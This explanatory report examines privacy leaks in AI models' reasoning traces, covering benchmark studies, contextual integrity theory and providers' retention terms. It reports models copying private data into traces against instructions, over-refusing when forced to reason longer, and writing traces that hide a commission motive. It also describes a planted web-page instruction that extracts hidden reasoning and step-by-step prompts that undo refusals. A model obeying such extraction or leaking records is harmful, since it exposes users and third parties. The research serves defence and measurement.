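# Privacy and confidentiality in the reasoning traces of AI models

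## Reasoning traces, who can read them, and what privacy means for them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The final answer is the part of the output meant for the user or the next program. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers to expect traces of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

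A trace often repeats private details that the answer leaves out, such as a name, a diagnosis, a password or a client's plans. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested models as personal assistants and found that their traces held plenty of sensitive user data, which could get out in several ways. The paper disputes the common assumption that private details in a trace do no harm because the trace is internal.

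### From prompt to trace to answer

Earlier chat models usually wrote out their reasoning only when a user asked them to think step by step, and the reasoning fell under the same rules as the rest of the reply. Reasoning models learn to write out their reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this training in effect searches for the traces that best help the model reach a high-scoring answer, and it leaves the trace as a private space where the model isn't penalised for anything it writes. If the score depends only on the answer, nothing in this stage of training discourages a model from copying a diagnosis into the trace.

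The model generates the trace one token at a time, computing each token from the text before it, which is called the context. The trace can draw on any part of the context, including the user's messages and files, any stored profile, and instructions from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. An instruction to keep something confidential is therefore in the same context as the confidential information. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, add to the context as they work. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, Claude can also reason between tool calls, so the trace can draw on an email or a database record that Claude fetches halfway through a task.

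A personal assistant might hold a profile that includes its user's diagnosis of bipolar disorder when the user asks it to book a restaurant table for four. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used such bookings to study which user data an assistant should pass on. It argued that the task itself is usually enough to decide this, because it identifies the other party and the purpose before that party has asked anything. Green and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 20 invented profiles of 26 fields each, ranging from phone numbers to medications and mental health conditions. Their prompt gave the model the whole profile and asked it to share one field. It also told the model to keep unnecessary data out of both the trace and the answer, and to use placeholders such as [age] in the trace instead of the real values.

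### The life of a trace

The booking trace starts on whichever machine runs the model. Some operators run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own servers, so their engineers can read the full raw trace. Others rent a model over the internet from a provider, the company that runs it. The raw trace then starts on the provider's servers, and the provider decides what to send the operator.

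The three largest American providers release very little of their models' reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. It offers developers a summary written by a second model, and its newest models send no readable trace unless the developer requests that summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a default in which developers receive only the final output. A summary may or may not repeat the diagnosis, and it can be read by the operator's engineers and, if the app displays it, by the user.

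Anthropic and Google also attach an encrypted record of the reasoning to the response, and OpenAI does so when the developer has turned storage off. The operator's software sends this record back with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Neither the operator nor anyone who steals the operator's files can read the record, but the provider can. OpenAI describes its limits on reusing these records as a safeguard against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which suggests that user privacy is not the main motive.

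A hidden trace can still leak. Green and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to repeat any text beginning with a typical reasoning phrase, such as "Okay," and models often complied. In the booking example, whoever controls the restaurant's web page could plant that instruction. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse requests that try to draw out their reasoning, which blocks some of these attempts. Accidental leaks are harder to rule out. In one of the restaurant tests by Green and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly with a placeholder and declined to give the user's age. But after the trace had ended, the model began reasoning again and wrote in the visible answer that the user was 41.

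The operator can then log whatever it receives of the trace, and the provider can log the raw text. In the mode of Google's interface that stores conversations, the trace records stay on Google's servers and the developer never handles them. How long any copy lasts depends on the provider's retention terms. While a copy exists, a monitor (a person or program that reads traces to detect misbehaviour) may read it. If a program flags the booking trace, staff at the provider or the operator may open it and find the diagnosis.

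Anthropic's newer models keep the traces of all earlier turns in the context by default, and OpenAI adopted the same default with its GPT-5.6 models. If a user books dinner and then asks the assistant for a letter to an employer, the diagnosis may still be in the context during the second task, in a trace the user has never seen. If a developer edits an earlier message to remove the diagnosis, OpenAI's latest models lose the reasoning after that point in the conversation, and Anthropic's server may reject the request.

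### Privacy as appropriate flow

Whether any of these readers *should* see the diagnosis is a different question from whether they can. Most technical work on the subject answers it using contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is private when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which ideas of privacy as secrecy did little to explain. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a fuller statement, in which a norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass). All five must be specified for the verdict to be unambiguous.

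In the booking, the assistant is the sender, the user is the subject and the restaurant is the recipient. The transmission principle is roughly that the assistant shares only what the booking requires. A name, a time and a party size fit that principle. The type of data alone is little help in judging what fits. A nut allergy and the diagnosis are both health information, but only the allergy fits, because the kitchen needs to know about it. The diagnosis would be appropriate in a message to the user's psychiatrist.

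Three outcomes are possible in the example:

| Outcome | The trace | The message to the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trace and answer | "They need a name, a time and a party size. The [diagnosis] is irrelevant." | Name, time, four guests |
| Hidden leak | "The user has bipolar disorder. The restaurant has no need to know." | Name, time, four guests |
| Leak in both | "The user has bipolar disorder. The restaurant has no need to know." | Name, time, four guests, and a note that the user's bipolar disorder does not affect the booking |

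A trace leak is private data that appears in the trace against an instruction or a norm, whether or not it also appears in the answer. A hidden leak is a trace leak that does not appear in the final answer. Green and colleagues gave the pattern in the bottom row its own label when they classified leaks. In their example, the answer refuses to share and then explains that the user's chronic back pain is not essential for the restaurant agent.

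An assistant could avoid all leaks in its messages by sending none, but then it couldn't complete tasks such as booking a table. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested models that pass information to one another in dialogue, and none of the seven sending models combined a high rate of task completion with a low rate of leakage. Models that shared more of what the task needed also leaked more of what they should have withheld.

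Under Nissenbaum's theory, a hidden leak is not automatically a privacy violation. She uses "flow" for the passage of information from one party to another, and she denies that leakage is a harm in itself. The provider already received the diagnosis in the prompt, so no new party learns anything when the model copies it into a trace that nobody opens. That changes once the trace reaches a reviewer, the restaurant, or a log that the operator's contractors can search.

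Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, make a version of this point about the whole research field. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and judged that eight, including the work behind the restaurant example, had replaced its definition of privacy with something narrower, such as counting leaks, minimising data or checking compliance with a statute. The criticism is fair as theory, and it limits what we can conclude from a leak count, which measures exposed text even though the harm depends on who reads it. The count is still useful because each extra copy of the diagnosis must be secured and eventually deleted, and because a user who has told the assistant to keep the diagnosis out of the trace has set a norm that the model breaks by including it.

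The theory can also allow new flows of information. A monitor that reads everyone's traces is a recipient that no patient or diner had in mind. Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, then weighs the new practice by the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In her medical example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same purpose can also justify reporting an infectious disease to health officials against a patient's wishes. She has also grown more sympathetic to a sixth parameter, the *use* of the information. It would matter for traces because a provider that keeps a trace to continue a conversation and later trains a model on it has changed the use without changing the recipient.

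### Whose information, and where it came from

The diagnosis belongs to the user, and if only the user reads the trace, little has gone wrong. This no longer holds when the information is about someone else. Suppose the assistant searches the user's email for the guest list and finds that one guest is pregnant and has told only the host. Anyone other than the host who reads the trace is a wrong recipient, and the guest never agreed to deal with an AI system. Some tests target this kind of data. In the privacy test from *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), the prompt contains the names and identifying details of five people, and the model must respond to a request for one person's details.

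Operators and their clients have secrets too. The booking service's instructions might include a password for the reservation system, or the commission that each restaurant pays, and in that case the user is the person who should not see the raw trace. For a law firm's assistant, the secret might be the name of a company that a client plans to buy. Such facts may involve no personal data, so privacy law may not cover them, but a duty of confidence can still apply.

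How information enters a trace matters as much as whom it belongs to, because the remedies differ. Most of the leaks that Green and colleagues found in traces were simple copying, as when a model was asked about the user's age and wrote the age in its trace. Software can in principle mask such values before the model sees them.

Inference is harder to block. If the profile listed lithium but no diagnosis, masking diagnoses would not stop the model from writing that the user probably has bipolar disorder. Nissenbaum illustrates this kind of inference with an old puzzle. A priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest later greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that the guest admitted to the murder. Agents are well placed to make such connections because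 they gather information from many tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found hidden leaks of this kind, in which some traces contained sensitive conclusions that nobody had typed in and that the final answers omitted.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, warn against two opposite mistakes about inference. The first is to believe that AI can infer everything from everything, so protecting particular categories of data is pointless. They reply that many such inferences rest on poor evidence about complicated human traits. The second is to rely on categories alone, even though harmless-looking data can yield sensitive conclusions. The first warning matters for reasoning traces because a trace may record a wrong guess about someone's health, and a later reader may take it for a fact.

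Memorised data comes from the model's training, not from the prompt or an inference, so masking the prompt does not stop the model from reproducing it. The usual proposals are to clean the training data or to apply unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces specific information. Most research on privacy in language models has focused on memorisation, as Green and colleagues note, but the main privacy problem with traces is data that is already in the context.

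### Why safety researchers want to read traces

Privacy is harder to handle because traces are useful. They are among the few ways people can see how a model arrived at an action. One measure of their value for this is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace states what actually led the model to its answer. If the assistant picks a restaurant because the restaurant pays the operator a commission, but the trace mentions only the user's love of Thai food, the trace is unfaithful. Researchers often test for faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in the trace.

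Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its trace. It depends on both the monitor's skill and the model, and it does not require a perfectly faithful trace. An alert monitor may still catch an assistant that looks up the commission table and then praises the Thai food. Leak tests measure neither monitorability nor faithfulness. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) states explicitly that they record which words a trace exposes, not whether the trace is a true account of the model's reasoning.

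OpenAI compared monitors that read traces with monitors given only actions and final answers, using 13 evaluations of behaviour including deception, bias and cheating on tasks. The monitors that read traces did substantially better in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Green and colleagues found that longer traces also contain more private data. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model easier to monitor while also revealing more private details, such as a diagnosis.

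That leaves three questions. How much private information do traces disclose, and to whom? What duties do data protection law, professional secrecy and contracts place on those who hold traces? How much does keeping private information out reduce the quality of a model's work and the trace's usefulness as evidence of what the model is doing?

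## Benchmark tests of private data in reasoning traces

Three benchmark studies measure how much private information appears in reasoning traces. In each, researchers put details of invented people into a prompt and searched the model's output for those details. The leak rates range from 3% to 99%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as a leak, so the rates mean little unless the reader knows how each study was set up.

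### Assistants told to keep data out of the trace

The restaurant booking is one of eight scenarios in the test that Green and colleagues built. The scenarios, combined with the 20 profiles and their 26 fields, give 4,160 prompts. Labels from the original AirGapAgent benchmark show whether each field is appropriate to share in a given scenario. For example, a doctor's office may have the user's age, but a restaurant may not. The researchers measured utility as the share of appropriate requests in which the model provides the field. They measured privacy as the share of prompts for which the text contains no inappropriate data, scoring the trace and the answer separately.

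To find the data, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, list every personal detail in a text, and then matched the list against the profile. They checked this detector by running the larger GPT-4o on 100 traces and comparing the two models' results by hand. GPT-4o-mini found at least as much as GPT-4o in 93 of them. A larger detector would therefore have added little, though the check can't reveal leaks that both models missed.

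The first version of the study, from June 2025, covered 13 models, and the version published that November covered 17. Some were ordinary chat models that served as a comparison. The main trace results come from eight reasoning models, all open-weight:

| Model | Traces with a placeholder | Traces with real profile data | Answers containing trace text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.5% | 51.9% | 2.3% |
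| R1-Llama-70B | 0.4% | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0.2% | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.5% | 51.4% | 0.3% |
| s1-32B | 0.8% | 19.1% | 26.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 0.9% | 78.0% | 5.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.1% | 54.6% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 6.0% |

DeepSeek made the R1-Llama and R1-Qwen models by distilling its R1 model into Llama and Qwen models. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

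Seven of the eight models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer. That alone is weak evidence that they disobeyed the prompt, because placeholders were optional and a trace that never refers to a value doesn't need one. The column for real data is stronger evidence. Seven models put real data in about half of their traces or more, even though the prompt described keeping unnecessary user data out of the reasoning as "of paramount importance". The count appears to include any profile field, so some of those traces may have contained only data that the task allowed the model to share.

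How developers train a model to reason seems to matter a great deal. Four of the models (R1-Qwen-32B, s1, s1.1 and QwQ) started from the same Qwen model, yet their rates range from 19% to 78%. But the low rate for s1 may be partly an artefact, because s1 wrote trace-like text in 26.4% of its answers, and any details there would not show up in its trace.

On average, trace text slipped into 5.55% of answers, or 2.6% when s1 is excluded. The researchers looked for phrases that typically open a trace, such as "Okay," so the figure measures misplaced reasoning, some of which may have contained nothing private. Other people can also extract traces deliberately.

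A prompt that asks for a specific field gives the model a strong reason to look it up. Green and colleagues therefore also used AgentDAM, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated versions of a shopping site, the forum Reddit and the software platform GitLab. The model receives an email or a chat as background for its task. This background contains sensitive details that the task doesn't require and that nobody asks for. The model can take up to ten actions, and GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each action, or the reasoning behind it, mentions those details, even in paraphrase.

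The reasoning models wrote traces up to six times as long as those of ordinary models told to think step by step, and the longer traces contained more private data. The reasoning models revealed much less in their actions. Depending on the model, 84% to 95% of tasks involved no leak in any action. This may be partly because the models completed only 13% to 42% of the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to leak.

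The study has less evidence on closed models. The researchers ran 624 of the booking prompts on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and could see only summaries of the traces. The privacy score was 59.2% for o4-mini's summaries and 76.1% for its answers, compared with 66.5% and 89.8% for Claude's. OpenAI returned a summary for only about 8% of the prompts, so the score for o4-mini's summaries comes from a small and possibly unusual sample. The results still give developers a reason not to rely on summarising to filter out private data.

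### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models differ in more than the length of their traces, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. Green and colleagues therefore forced the same models to reason for a fixed number of tokens. They used R1-Qwen-14B, QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-70B on the 624 prompts, which cover three of the 20 profiles, and repeated every run three times with different random seeds. Without a set budget, the models wrote traces of about 350 tokens. Based on that length, the researchers tested budgets of 0, 175, 350, 700 and 1,050 tokens.

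If a model started to end its trace before using up its budget, the researchers' software replaced the end-of-trace marker with a phrase such as "But, wait," and the model continued. Once the trace reached the budget, the software added a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and the model wrote its answer. With a budget of zero, the trace contained only that sentence.

Going from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy of the answers by 9.85 percentage points on average but lowered the privacy of the traces by 12.35 points. Utility fell by 7.8 points for R1-Qwen-14B and 3.5 points for R1-Llama-70B, and stayed roughly level for QwQ.

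The researchers give one explanation for all three changes. Each "But, wait" makes the model reconsider the request, and it handles the private value again as it does so. It is then more likely to refuse, even when it should have granted the request, which lowers utility. The gain in answer privacy therefore looks more like general caution than better judgement about who should receive which information.

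A problem with this design is that "But, wait" adds doubt as well as length. A model that reasons for 1,050 tokens because a task is difficult might not become more cautious. The increase in trace leaks probably depends less on the wording, because a longer text has more places for a value to appear and a single appearance counts as a leak.

Turning reasoning off lowered the three models' utility by 10.75 points on average, and sometimes they reasoned anyway. In one example, a model reasoned despite a sentence stating that it had finished thinking, wrote that the user was 34, and then refused to give the user's age.

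### Copied values and misjudged requests

To learn why leaks happen, Green and colleagues labelled 200 of them by hand, 100 from traces and 100 from answers. A leak could receive more than one label, and the reported percentages are evidently shares of labels, since 74.8% can't be a share of 100 leaks.

Plain recollection, in which the model copied one value, accounted for 74.8% of the trace-leak labels. Recollection of several values accounted for another 16.5%, and references to the user by name for 6.8%. The researchers compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant.

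The leaks in answers had more varied causes:

| Cause of the answer leak | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood context | 39.8% | An interviewer may know how much the user exercises, because the job might be physical |
| Relative sensitivity | 15.6% | Hobbies are fine to share, because they are less sensitive than a social security number |
| Good faith | 10.9% | If the doctor's office asks for the number, it must have a medical reason |
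| Repeated reasoning | 9.4% | The model starts reasoning again in the answer and states the value |
| No explicit rule | 7.0% | Nothing forbids sharing the email address, so the model shares it |

The two kinds of leak need different remedies. Software can remove a copied value without understanding the situation, because it only has to recognise the value and replace it with a placeholder. The researchers' redaction method, RANA, does this to the finished trace before the model answers. A developer could also train the model to write the placeholder itself.

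Neither remedy would correct a model that treats an interviewer as entitled to know about the user's exercise habits. Such a model can write the placeholder [exercise hours] throughout its trace, conclude that sharing is fine, and take the number from the profile in the prompt. It needs better judgement about what each recipient should know. Better judgement wouldn't clean up the trace, though, because a model could correctly withhold a diagnosis from every restaurant and still write it in the trace each time. The two problems overlap mostly in the 9.4% of labels for repeated reasoning, where a cleaner trace or a firmer boundary between trace and answer would help directly.

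The sample is small, and the researchers who designed the categories also applied them. The contrast is large enough that some relabelling wouldn't reverse it. The exact shares are less reliable, particularly for the rarer causes, some of which are based on about ten labels.

### Prompts that ask for visible steps

*Safer Reasoning Traces* reports much higher rates. Average leakage rose from 52.3% to 86.3% when the prompt told the model to think step by step. The study covers six models and 11 types of PII (personally identifiable information, such as a name, an email address or a card number), with 100 runs for each combination of model, type and prompt style. It also compares detectors for such leaks.

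| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |

This table counts leaks in the models' output, not in the hidden traces of reasoning models. Each test began with a message in which the user proposed a simulated study, gave a detail such as an email address, and stated that the scenario was fictional. The plain prompt then asked for the detail, for instance by telling the model to list any email addresses relevant to the study. The step-by-step prompt asked what the detail was, told the model to recall the earlier conversation and explain its thinking, and required a list of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The researchers counted a leak if the full value appeared anywhere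 in the output.

Both prompts ask for the data, so the test counts a correct answer as a leak. The paper's appendix presents the step-by-step rates for each type of PII as "accuracy". The researchers assume an assistant whose policy forbids it to restate PII, but the prompts they print contain no such rule. The user also supplied the detail, so it is hard to identify a wrong recipient. By the standard of contextual integrity, many of these leaks would be appropriate flows of information.

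The steps are visible text that the model wrote on request, and two of the six models, Llama and Mixtral, are not reasoning models. In 35% of cases, o3 responded that it could not share its internal reasoning. The two prompts also differ in more than the request for steps. The question "what is the email address?" is more pointed than a request to list anything relevant, which may account for some of the 34-point increase.

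The study does show that changing the prompt can easily undo a refusal. Llama gave the email address in 1% of runs with the plain prompt and 100% with the step-by-step one, and its rate for credit card numbers rose from 0% to 91%. Claude Opus never gave a card number, but its rate for social security numbers rose from 0% to 51%. Across all models, step-by-step prompts drew out names, jobs and similar details in 98% of runs, and card and social security numbers in 55%. An operator who asks a model to explain its reasoning, perhaps to make a product more transparent, could weaken protections that worked before.

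A second experiment in the study limited how many tokens a model could spend on reasoning. In four of the five models tested, leakage jumped when the limit rose from zero to 138 tokens, then stayed roughly flat up to 1,035. Leakage from o3 kept rising, from 0% at 138 tokens to 57% at the highest limit, which the researchers attributed to low limits cutting off its responses. Green and colleagues found a steady increase, but their method forced models to continue reasoning, whereas a limit only stops them from writing more. If a model gives the requested value in its first hundred tokens, repeating it later doesn't add to the leakage count.

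### Other people's records

In both of those studies, the private details belong to the user. The harder case is a system that holds records about many people and serves one of them at a time. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) red-teamed such a system, attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. He built the test around Apertus, an open Swiss model meant for institutions such as hospitals and public administrations, and compared it with models from five other families.

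In one scenario, the assistant runs a hospital's patient portal. Its prompt contains three invented records, for the logged-in patient, another patient whose data they want, and a bystander. Each record lists a name, birth date, address, social security number, email address, bank account number, diagnosis and file number. A rule allows the model to give personal data only to the person it concerns and forbids it to pass on anyone else's data, even in part or in translation. There are 90 scenarios, which combine five settings, three languages for the rule and six for the request. Each scenario has seven requests, for a total of 630 requests.

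One request simply asks for the other patient's number and diagnosis. Three more are baits, in which the user states a wrong value and asks the assistant to correct it. The rest ask for a translation, a summary or an export of the records. Software checks the output for any identifier other than the name. Eight of the models can reason before answering, and their results with reasoning turned on are as follows:

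| Model | Leak in answer | Hidden leak | Leak in either | Hidden leak with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% | 5% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% | not run |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% | 17% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

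The percentages are shares of complete replies, excluding those in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning. Hidden leaks range from 3% to 49%, but that column is a poor way to rank the models. Apertus 8B has few hidden leaks mainly because most of its leaks also reach the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think has the most hidden leaks but exposed records in far fewer replies overall.

Testing only a model's answers can mislead. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of answers that leaked a protected record from 55% to 42%, but another 22% of replies contained the record only in the trace, so total exposure rose to 65%. Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce leaks in answers either. For Apertus 8B, it raised them from 69% to 79%. In the *Loose Lips* dialogues, Qwen's reasoning variants leaked more than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, the 4-billion-parameter variants were among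 the worst leakers both with and without reasoning, so the reasoning mode can't fully explain the leaks.

The traces help explain the effect of the baits. To say whether a number is right, a model has to compare it with the record, and it usually does so in writing. In many traces, the model then applied the confidentiality rule only to the fields that the user hadn't mentioned. One Apertus trace reads, "We must not reveal any other personal data. So just correct the number." Green and colleagues found the same kind of misjudgement behind most answer leaks.

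Olmo 3.1 32B Think handled the baits far better. It leaked the number in only 3 of 270 answers. In 86% of the cases where the answer didn't leak, the trace included the reasoning that confirming or correcting the number would itself disclose it. But the traces restated the true number in 252 of the 270 cases, so a monitor reading them for this careful reasoning would usually see the protected number too.

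Otroshi Shahreza also ran the requests with an added instruction not to repeat any personal data in the reasoning. The main rule had covered only what the model could pass on to the user, so hidden leaks arguably did not break it, but they did break the added instruction. Hidden leak rates still changed little in the seven models he tested this way, and the only significant change was an increase, from 13% to 17%, in Olmo 3 7B Think.

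Some traces contained protected records even when the question had nothing to do with them. Olmo 3 7B Think restated another person's data in 8% of replies to a question about opening hours and in 32% of replies to a question about a form's deadline. The other models in this check did so in 0% to 7% of replies. The problem mostly occurs in one small model, but it shows that limiting what users may ask won't always keep a record out of the trace.

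A record leaked only in the trace can also reach a later answer. Otroshi Shahreza took conversations in which the first answer had withheld a record but the trace had repeated it. He removed the record from the prompt, left the trace in the conversation, and had the user ask what the assistant had found. Olmo 3 7B Think then revealed part of the record in 8 of 57 cases, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The other four models in this test never did. These rates are low, but deleting the record from the prompt had not fully removed it from the system, because a copy remained in the trace.

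The study measured exposure in Apertus 8B's traces at several stages of training. Exposure had already reached 88% after supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output), and it stayed between 87% and 91% through the later stages. The 88% figure is unreliable because nearly half of the traces at that stage ran out of tokens, mostly in repetitive loops. The result still suggests that models can learn from example traces to expose private data, before any reward is involved. This complicates the explanation that traces leak because reinforcement learning leaves them unchecked.

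### What each study counts as a leak

| Study | Whose data | What the prompt required | What counted as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, booking test | The user's, requested by an outside party | Keep unnecessary data out of both trace and answer | A value that GPT-4o-mini extracted and that matched the profile |
| *Safer Reasoning Traces* | The user's, requested in the same conversation | Provide the value, in one version with visible steps | The full value anywhere in the output |
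| Otroshi Shahreza | Another person's, requested by the logged-in user | Never give one person's data to another | Any identifier except the name, in trace or answer |

These differences make it pointless to average the studies' results or rank models across them. The booking test comes closest to measuring whether a model obeys a privacy instruction about its trace. In the records test, it is clearest who is harmed and who wrongly receives the information. The rates in *Safer Reasoning Traces* are better read as a measure of how readily a model repeats a detail on request.

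All three counts can miss information that a model conveys in other words. If a trace described a bipolar diagnosis as "a serious mood disorder", exact matching would miss it. Answers can also disclose a fact without containing any identifier. When Otroshi Shahreza asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. Anyone who knew that pattern could infer from a refusal that the person was more likely to have a diagnosis.

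Traces are also harder to score than answers. Otroshi Shahreza had two language models check his software's verdicts, and they agreed with it on about 95% of answers but only 85% and 74% of traces. They generally found more leaks in the traces than the software did, partly because the software was designed to ignore a diagnosis that the user had already named in the question. A difference of a few points between two models' trace-leak rates is therefore weak evidence that one leaks more than the other.

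### Stronger models and real users

None of these studies establishes how often the strongest current models put private data in their traces. The booking test used models from 2025. The records test included newer ones, but the largest had 70 billion parameters. In each of the four model families in that test, the larger model exposed records in fewer replies than the smaller one, so the strongest models might do better. But DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 600 billion parameters, still put real data in 49% of its traces in the booking test.

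*AgentCIScope* (2026) provides some evidence about more capable models, though its rates are for whole agent tasks rather than traces. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks but still leaked private data in 32.5% of tasks on a single run. The leak rate was 45.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 49.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Over repeated runs, the rate rose to 46.0% for Opus 5 and 68.7% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 leaked less in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenClaw, another agent program, so the software around the model also matters. An agent could leak private data through its messages while keeping it out of its trace, or do the reverse, so these rates can't replace the missing trace measurements.

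Invented profiles give researchers a complete list of the private values and put no real person at risk, but they have limits. They tend to be tidy, with labelled fields close to the question, which may make copying more likely than in a long, rambling conversation. Real conversations, however, mention relatives and colleagues and contain stray clues from which a model can draw conclusions, and a check against a fixed list of fields would miss most of those. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Invented people can also be implausible. In the Swiss records, four of the five personas with a pregnancy diagnosis were born between 1958 and 1977.

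The rates also depend on prompts that researchers wrote to provoke leaks. A rate of 50% in the records test doesn't mean that half of a hospital's conversations would expose a patient, and estimating that share would take data from systems in real use. The missing results for the strongest models would be easier to obtain, in principle. Outside researchers can't measure them while the main American providers withhold raw traces, but the providers could run the same prompts on their own models and publish the leak rates without releasing the traces.

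## What is known from deployed systems

The benchmark researchers could count leaks because they had both the private values and the traces. Outsiders rarely have both for a deployed system, because the user knows which details are sensitive and the provider usually holds the trace. Most of what outsiders know comes from providers' documentation, a study of session logs that developers had posted online, and a test in which a security company planted fake secrets in prompts.

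### Who holds the trace

Arrangements for developers in late 2026 differ by provider. The last row of the table shows Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model, running on an operator's own servers.

| Model provider | Who holds the raw trace | What the developer can read | How the trace reaches the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | A summary, on request | OpenAI stores it, or the developer's software sends back an encrypted record |
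| Anthropic | Anthropic | A summary, which the newest models send only on request | The developer's software sends back an encrypted record |
| Google | Google | Only the final answer, by default | Google stores it, or the developer's software sends back an encrypted record |
| Qwen, self-hosted | The operator | The full trace | The operator's software keeps it or drops it |

A patient who uses a hospital's assistant can't tell from the screen which row applies, or whether the hospital or an outside company holds the full trace.

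Developers can easily overlook the encrypted record of a model's reasoning. *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's specification, which requires each reasoning item to have a summary field but allows the field to be empty. A developer who opens a log may find an empty summary beside a long string of characters, with no indication that the string contains sensitive information such as a diagnosis.

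### Storage and zero data retention

OpenAI stores two kinds of data from its API, the interface developers use to reach its models: abuse monitoring logs and application state, which is the data a feature must save to work. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The Responses API, one way to call the models, saves response data for at least 30 days by default, and the stored-conversations feature keeps data until the developer deletes it.

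OpenAI says the logged content includes "prompts and responses", which leaves open whether a hidden trace counts as part of the response. If it does, a diagnosis that a model repeated in its trace while booking a restaurant could remain in a log for a month.

API customers can get zero data retention if OpenAI approves their application. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and not to make them available to staff. Features such as stored conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs may still save data. The machines that run the model may also hold encrypted data computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours, to avoid processing the same text again. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's terms apply to the data the tool receives.

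OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer, if it gives written notice in advance. One of two other arrangements then applies, which OpenAI calls Private Retention and Safety Retention:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps | Whether staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses in logs for up to 30 days, plus anything a feature saves | Not ruled out |
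| Zero data retention | Nothing after the request, apart from the exceptions | No, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that software flags as a possible breach of OpenAI's rules or the customer's agreement | Yes |

These terms are OpenAI's alone, and customers of Anthropic or Google have to check those companies' terms separately.

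Deleting everything after each request makes it harder to detect misuse that becomes visible only over several requests. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a proposed solution called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the content in its own storage, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems then look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. If this works as described, software can process sensitive content, such as a diagnosis, without any OpenAI employee seeing it.

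Zero data retention is also one reason providers send encrypted traces to the customer. As TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) explains, a provider that has promised not to store a conversation can't keep the trace for the next turn itself. The provider then holds less data, but how long the customer's copy lasts depends on how the customer manages its files.

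### Private data in published traces

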